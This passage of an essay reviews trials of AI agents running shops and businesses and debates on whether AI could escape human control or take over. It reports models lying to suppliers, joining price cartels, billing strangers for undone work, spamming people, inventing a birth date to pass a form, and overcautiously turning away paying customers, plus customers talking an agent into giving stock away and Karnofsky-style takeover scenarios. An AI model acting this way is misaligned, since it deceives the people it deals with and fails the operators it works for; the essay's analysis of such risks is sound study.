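A similar trial at the *Wall Street Journal* went no better. One agent ran a kiosk and another acted as chief executive, and they started with $1,000. According to Futurism, they bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. The newspaper's reporters persuaded the agent running the kiosk to give away all its stock.

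In the second phase of Project Vend, Anthropic used newer models, opened shops in New York and London, and gave Claudius more tools, including one that created payment links so that Claudius could collect the money before ordering the goods. Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, another agent called Seymour Cash. The business became profitable. The Decoder reports that discounts fell by about 80 per cent and giveaways by half, although Cash had trouble asserting its authority.

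The people who got tungsten cubes from Claudius were not more intelligent than the model in general. They had found a weakness they could exploit repeatedly, like the amateur who learned to beat KataGo. Claudius recovered through better tools and procedures as well as better models, much as human shopkeepers have improved through practices such as bookkeeping.

### One simulated year

The results of Project Vend depend on the moods of particular customers, so Andon Labs also built a simulation, *Vending-Bench 2*. It gives a model $500 and a vending machine in an imaginary San Francisco, and the model's score is the money it has after a simulated year. The model has to find suppliers, haggle by email, restock the machine and pay a fee of $2 a day. Some suppliers try to cheat it, some go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds. A simulated year takes between 3,000 and 6,000 messages.

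GPT-6 Astra tops the leaderboard published in September 2026, with an average of $15,515, about 31 times its starting money. Scores have risen quickly. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Grok 4.7, from Elon Musk's company xAI, averages $10,537, compared with $35 for Grok 4.3. The score does not account for computation, which is also a resource. Running GPT-6 Astra for a year costs $810 in fees, more than its starting money, although it would still make a large profit after paying them. GPT-6 Sol scores 93 per cent as much for $104, so it does far better on Yudkowsky's ratio of results to resources.

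Some models cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 lied to a new supplier, saying that its previous distributor had charged about 21% less than it really had. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't been billed for. Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined a price cartel in all six of its games against other models, while Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and always rejected it. Andon Labs found no lies by GPT-6 Astra, the highest scorer, so dishonesty doesn't seem to be necessary for success.

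In the newest result, from November, Claude Fable 5.2 ranked only twelfth at running a vending machine for a year, according to the Chinese outlet 新智元 in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). It suspected that it was being tested and remembered reading the paper about the test. When a supplier went bankrupt, it correctly assumed that someone had arranged this. It placed small orders, missed the wholesale prices and haggled weakly. Its score may therefore reflect its suspicions more than its ability to run a shop.

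### Real customers

Unlike a simulated vending machine, which has customers from the first day, a new business has to find them. In *Bottleneck Labs' GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, the model was given a computer, $350, a working phone app with 61 users, and 24 hours to grow the business. It improved the app's code, then spent most of the day looking for a way to reach people. It gained five users and no new revenue.

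The same company then gave each of seven models $300 and a computer, and told them to make as much money as possible in 72 hours. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) reports that none of the models earned anything. Qwen 3.8, from the Chinese company Alibaba, sent so many emails that its providers blocked it, so it billed strangers for work it hadn't done. The invoices came to $12,431, and the experimenters cancelled them. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 addresses of people looking for jobs and sent them spam. Almost every agent chose to spend most of its time idle, and one stayed idle for more than 40 hours in a row.

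Andon Labs published the most careful of these trials on 5 December 2026. In *Andon Labs' Make Me a Million-Bench*, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses, with $1,000 per business. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that each business had a bank account, a debit card, a website and a way to take payments. The agents could not send unsolicited messages, had to deliver within 24 hours and had to sell something that a customer couldn't get by asking a chatbot.

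All fifteen businesses lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra lost the least, an average of $89, because it did so little. It spent only $65 per business on advertising, refused to accept websites' terms of service and sold nothing. It read the delivery rule so strictly that it turned away paying customers. Gemini 4 Neon made one sale and lost an average of $256. It twice invented a date of birth to get through a sign-up form.

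Claude Fable 5.2 made the other eleven sales, mostly of funeral programmes and reports that builders need for permits. It lost an average of $203 per business because it spent heavily on advertising. About 1.7 per cent of the people who clicked on its advertisements bought something, compared with a typical 4 per cent for businesses run by people. At 4 per cent, with the same number of clicks and the same average sale, its revenue would have been about $1,640 instead of $698. Its five businesses would then have lost around $70 in total instead of $1,013, before any extra cost of filling the orders. Andon Labs' view that the models are getting close to running a profitable business therefore seems reasonable.

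| Trial | Starting money | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench 2, GPT-6 Astra | $500 | one simulated year | $15,515 in the bank |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with a phone app | $350 | 24 hours | no new revenue |
| Seven models with a computer each | $300 each | 72 hours | no revenue |
| Make Me a Million-Bench, 15 businesses | $1,000 each | 77 hours | $826 in sales, average loss $183 |

Giving agents more money has not guaranteed success. An agent called Luna received $100,000 to open a shop in San Francisco, and *World's first AI store manager* reports that Luna haggled with suppliers and hired staff. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) suggests that by September 2026 the shop was losing money fast and had few customers. A Stockholm café that Andon Labs handed to another agent had a busier start, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*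 (2026).

Three days is far too short to judge a business. Most human founders would also be losing money by then, and nobody ran a comparison group of people under the same rules. The poor results may also reflect a lack of training. In the odds games, Stockfish had not been trained for the handicap and did much worse than Leela. Developers have had years to train models on mathematics and code, but much less reason to train them to find customers for funeral programmes.

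Even so, great ability in one area has so far not made up for inexperience in another. In 2026 a model could help to settle the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous problem in mathematics, and still fail to make a $1 profit on $1,000. A bank balance is as easy to check as a proof, but an agent has to wait for real people to change the balance, and it can't replay the same week a million times.

### What an AI starts with

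In these trials, an AI starts with money, accounts and a computer that it could not have got by itself. It is therefore in quite a different position from the soft animal in Yudkowsky's essay, and in some ways a much better one.

| | Early humans | AI systems of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | What a small group could remember and teach | Much of what humanity has written down |
| Numbers | Small populations that grew slowly | As many copies as the available computers can run |
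| Bodies | Their own hands | None, unless people connect them to robots |
| Upkeep | Food they found, and bodies that heal | Power stations, chip factories and technicians |
| Property | Whatever they could hold on to | Money and accounts in other people's names |
| Other parties | Predators that didn't understand them | People who want their help and can switch them off |

The last row can support either side of the argument. Nobody invited early humans to take part in an economy, whereas companies compete to give AI systems more work, and an AI doesn't have to break into a company where it already works. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August 2026 AI agents at the company were working six hours for every hour its employees worked.

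Humanity's rise began with a species that could feed itself and reproduce, and no AI system can yet do either. If every other large animal had vanished, early humans would have gone hungry for a while but survived. The computers that run today's AI depend on people, and without human upkeep they would stop as soon as something broke or the power failed.

### Power in tools and institutions

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people who fear superintelligence pay too much attention to intelligence and too little to power, meaning the ability to change one's environment. In their view, humans have hardly changed biologically since the distant past, but their knowledge and technology already make them superintelligent by their ancestors' standards. This is the cultural explanation of humanity's rise, and they draw a hopeful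 conclusion from it. If power comes from tools, they argue, then AI is another tool that adds to human power, and people should concentrate on keeping it from gaining power of its own.

They also expect AI's effects to take decades. Inventing a method, turning it into a useful product and getting people to adopt it are separate steps, and the last is usually the slowest. Factories gained little from electricity until their owners had rearranged the buildings and the work around it. Where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine, people adopt new systems more slowly still. During that time, people can restrict what AI systems can access, monitor them and keep the ability to stop them.

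Events have since moved faster than many people expected, and a follow-up written with Rishi Bommasani, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), differs in tone as a result. It calls AI transformative, predicts that its capabilities will keep improving quickly and treats AI doing AI research as a serious possibility. But it still argues that changes in people and organisations will determine how quickly AI's effects are felt. It describes a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, a description that fits the business trials fairly well.

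I find the historical part of this argument convincing. But people may not keep the power, because tools and institutions work for whoever can direct them. Cortés, for example, took over the Aztecs' tribute system. An AI system that could run companies, write persuasive messages and find flaws in software could also use institutions it had not created, if people let it.

What organisations let AI systems do depends a good deal on how closely they watch them. Wilmers and colleagues report that human attention now limits how much Anthropic's agents produce. Even employees in non-technical jobs would need half their working week to read everything their agents write, so they build tools to summarise and monitor the work instead. Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly cite this as an example of organisations setting the pace. But a company under pressure to go faster can remove the limit by reading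 less of what its agents write.

### Hundreds of millions of copies

Karnofsky's argument from numbers starts from the fact that training a model takes far more computation than running it. In *AI could defeat all of us combined*, he estimates that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same amount of computation to run several hundred million copies for about a year.

The estimate is easy to reproduce with round figures. Suppose that training takes 10<sup>30</sup> operations and that one copy at work uses 10<sup>14</sup> a second. Then

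$$\frac{10^{30}}{10^{14} \times 3.15 \times 10^{7}\ \text{seconds in a year}} \approx 317\ \text{million copies for a year}$$

Both inputs are very uncertain, and the result is proportional to each. But even a hundredth of this number would be more than three million workers working around the clock.

Karnofsky thinks that such a population of AI systems could earn or steal money, hire people and eventually find somewhere to keep its computers out of reach of the authorities. From there it could build its own forces. This answers the objection that one clever mind can't match a society, because the argument starts with a population the size of a society.

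Karnofsky's argument needs two further assumptions. The first is that the copies would work together against people, which a shared origin makes easier but doesn't guarantee. The second is that they could do everything a capable population can do. Copies share a system's gaps as well as its strengths, so a hundred million copies of a poor shopkeeper would lose money faster than one. Human beings differ, so one may notice a trick that another misses. Present systems are numerous enough, or soon could be, but they don't yet have the all-round competence that the argument assumes.

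### How hard extinction would be

The power to do great damage is also different from the power to kill everyone. Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon, researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, studied whether AI could kill everyone in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They started from the assumption that AI could not cause human extinction and tried to disprove it by considering nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate damage to the climate.

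The researchers found that nuclear war, disease and damage to the climate would each be very unlikely to cause human extinction, because people live almost everywhere, in enormous numbers, and they adapt. A nuclear war could kill billions, but the researchers did not think existing arsenals could kill everyone. A disease would probably leave survivors in isolated places, and something would then have to find them. Damaging the climate severely enough would take industry on a huge scale, which would be difficult to hide. However, the researchers could not rule out extinction from disease or climate damage, so they did not get the proof of safety they were looking for.

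They also identified what an AI would need in any of these cases. It would have to have human extinction as a goal, gain control over important physical systems, persuade or deceive people into helping it, and be able to keep running after humans were gone. These requirements are a useful answer to the suggestion that a clever enough system could wipe out humanity more or less at will.

AI's dependence on human workers is less relevant to the argument from humanity's rise, because that argument is about control. Humans gained control over chimpanzees without exterminating them, and the Spaniards ruled Mexico using the labour of the people they had conquered. An AI that depended on human workers would have a strong reason to keep them alive, and some reason to make sure they did what it wanted.

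### When AI could do without people

*How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a discussion between Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee in the magazine *Asterisk*, covers the last of RAND's requirements. Cotra, who works for the AI evaluation group METR, asks when AI systems could keep themselves going, and keep growing in number, if every human died. They would need to run the mines, power stations, chip factories and repair shops. She thinks they are more likely than not to be able to do this within ten years. Lee, who argued earlier that chess is a poor model of conflict, gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within twenty years. His middle estimate is fifty years, with a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

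Cotra and Lee disagree first about what is holding robots back. Cotra suspects that it is mainly their software, as she thinks it was with self-driving cars. If so, the humanoid robots that factories already produce could become useful quite suddenly once their software is good enough. GPT-6.2 Astra's 61 successes out of 100 slightly support her view, since that model was not built specifically for robots. Lee thinks the bodies are also inadequate. A human hand has many touch sensors, heals when cut and can work for decades. Simulation also leaves out the wear on a humanoid's motors.

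Lee's main evidence is how slowly useful machines spread. Six years before the discussion, he visited a company whose robots delivered lunches along pavements. They seemed to work well, so he expected to see them everywhere soon. The company grew, but the robots are still uncommon, perhaps because of maintenance costs and the small profit on each lunch.

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the number of robots and how long they last. Suppose that factories make 10,000 humanoids this year, a figure that Cotra uses, and that production doubles every year. Then

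$$\text{total built after } n \text{ years} = 10{,}000 \times (2^n - 1)$$

This reaches ten million after ten years, 100 million in the fourteenth year and a billion in the seventeenth. If ten million durable robots are enough, Cotra's ten years are just about possible. Lee is thinking of 100 million or a billion, and says that reaching those numbers would take 10 to 20 years from a good prototype, which he thinks nobody has yet. If each robot lasted only a week, keeping ten million at work would take 520 million new ones a year, and production would not reach that level until the seventeenth year. Production might not keep doubling for that long.

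Lee also worries about knowledge that nobody has written down. If everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, he thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Thousands of people in Taiwan know which settings a particular machine needs and what goes wrong without them. An AI with only the textbooks would lack this knowledge, as Wills lacked what the Yandruwandha knew. Cotra answers that companies will train AI systems on this kind of work because it is profitable, and that more capable systems will learn faster from their own mistakes. She also mentions that a superintelligence might develop tiny machines based on biology instead of using humanoid robots. Lee doubts that this could happen quickly, and present systems offer little evidence either way.

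AI might need far fewer people long before it could do without them. Cotra guesses that keeping today's AI systems running takes tens of millions of people, and she would like someone to measure the number and track it as it falls. Once it falls to thousands, a small group of willing or coerced helpers might be enough. Lee doubts it will fall that far, because a modern economy has a great many places, such as mines in Chile, that need people on site. He agrees that an AI could direct a society of willing workers through cameras and earpieces at least a decade before robots could replace them, but he hopes people would refuse to live like that. However, Luna's employees in San Francisco already take orders from an AI in return for wages.
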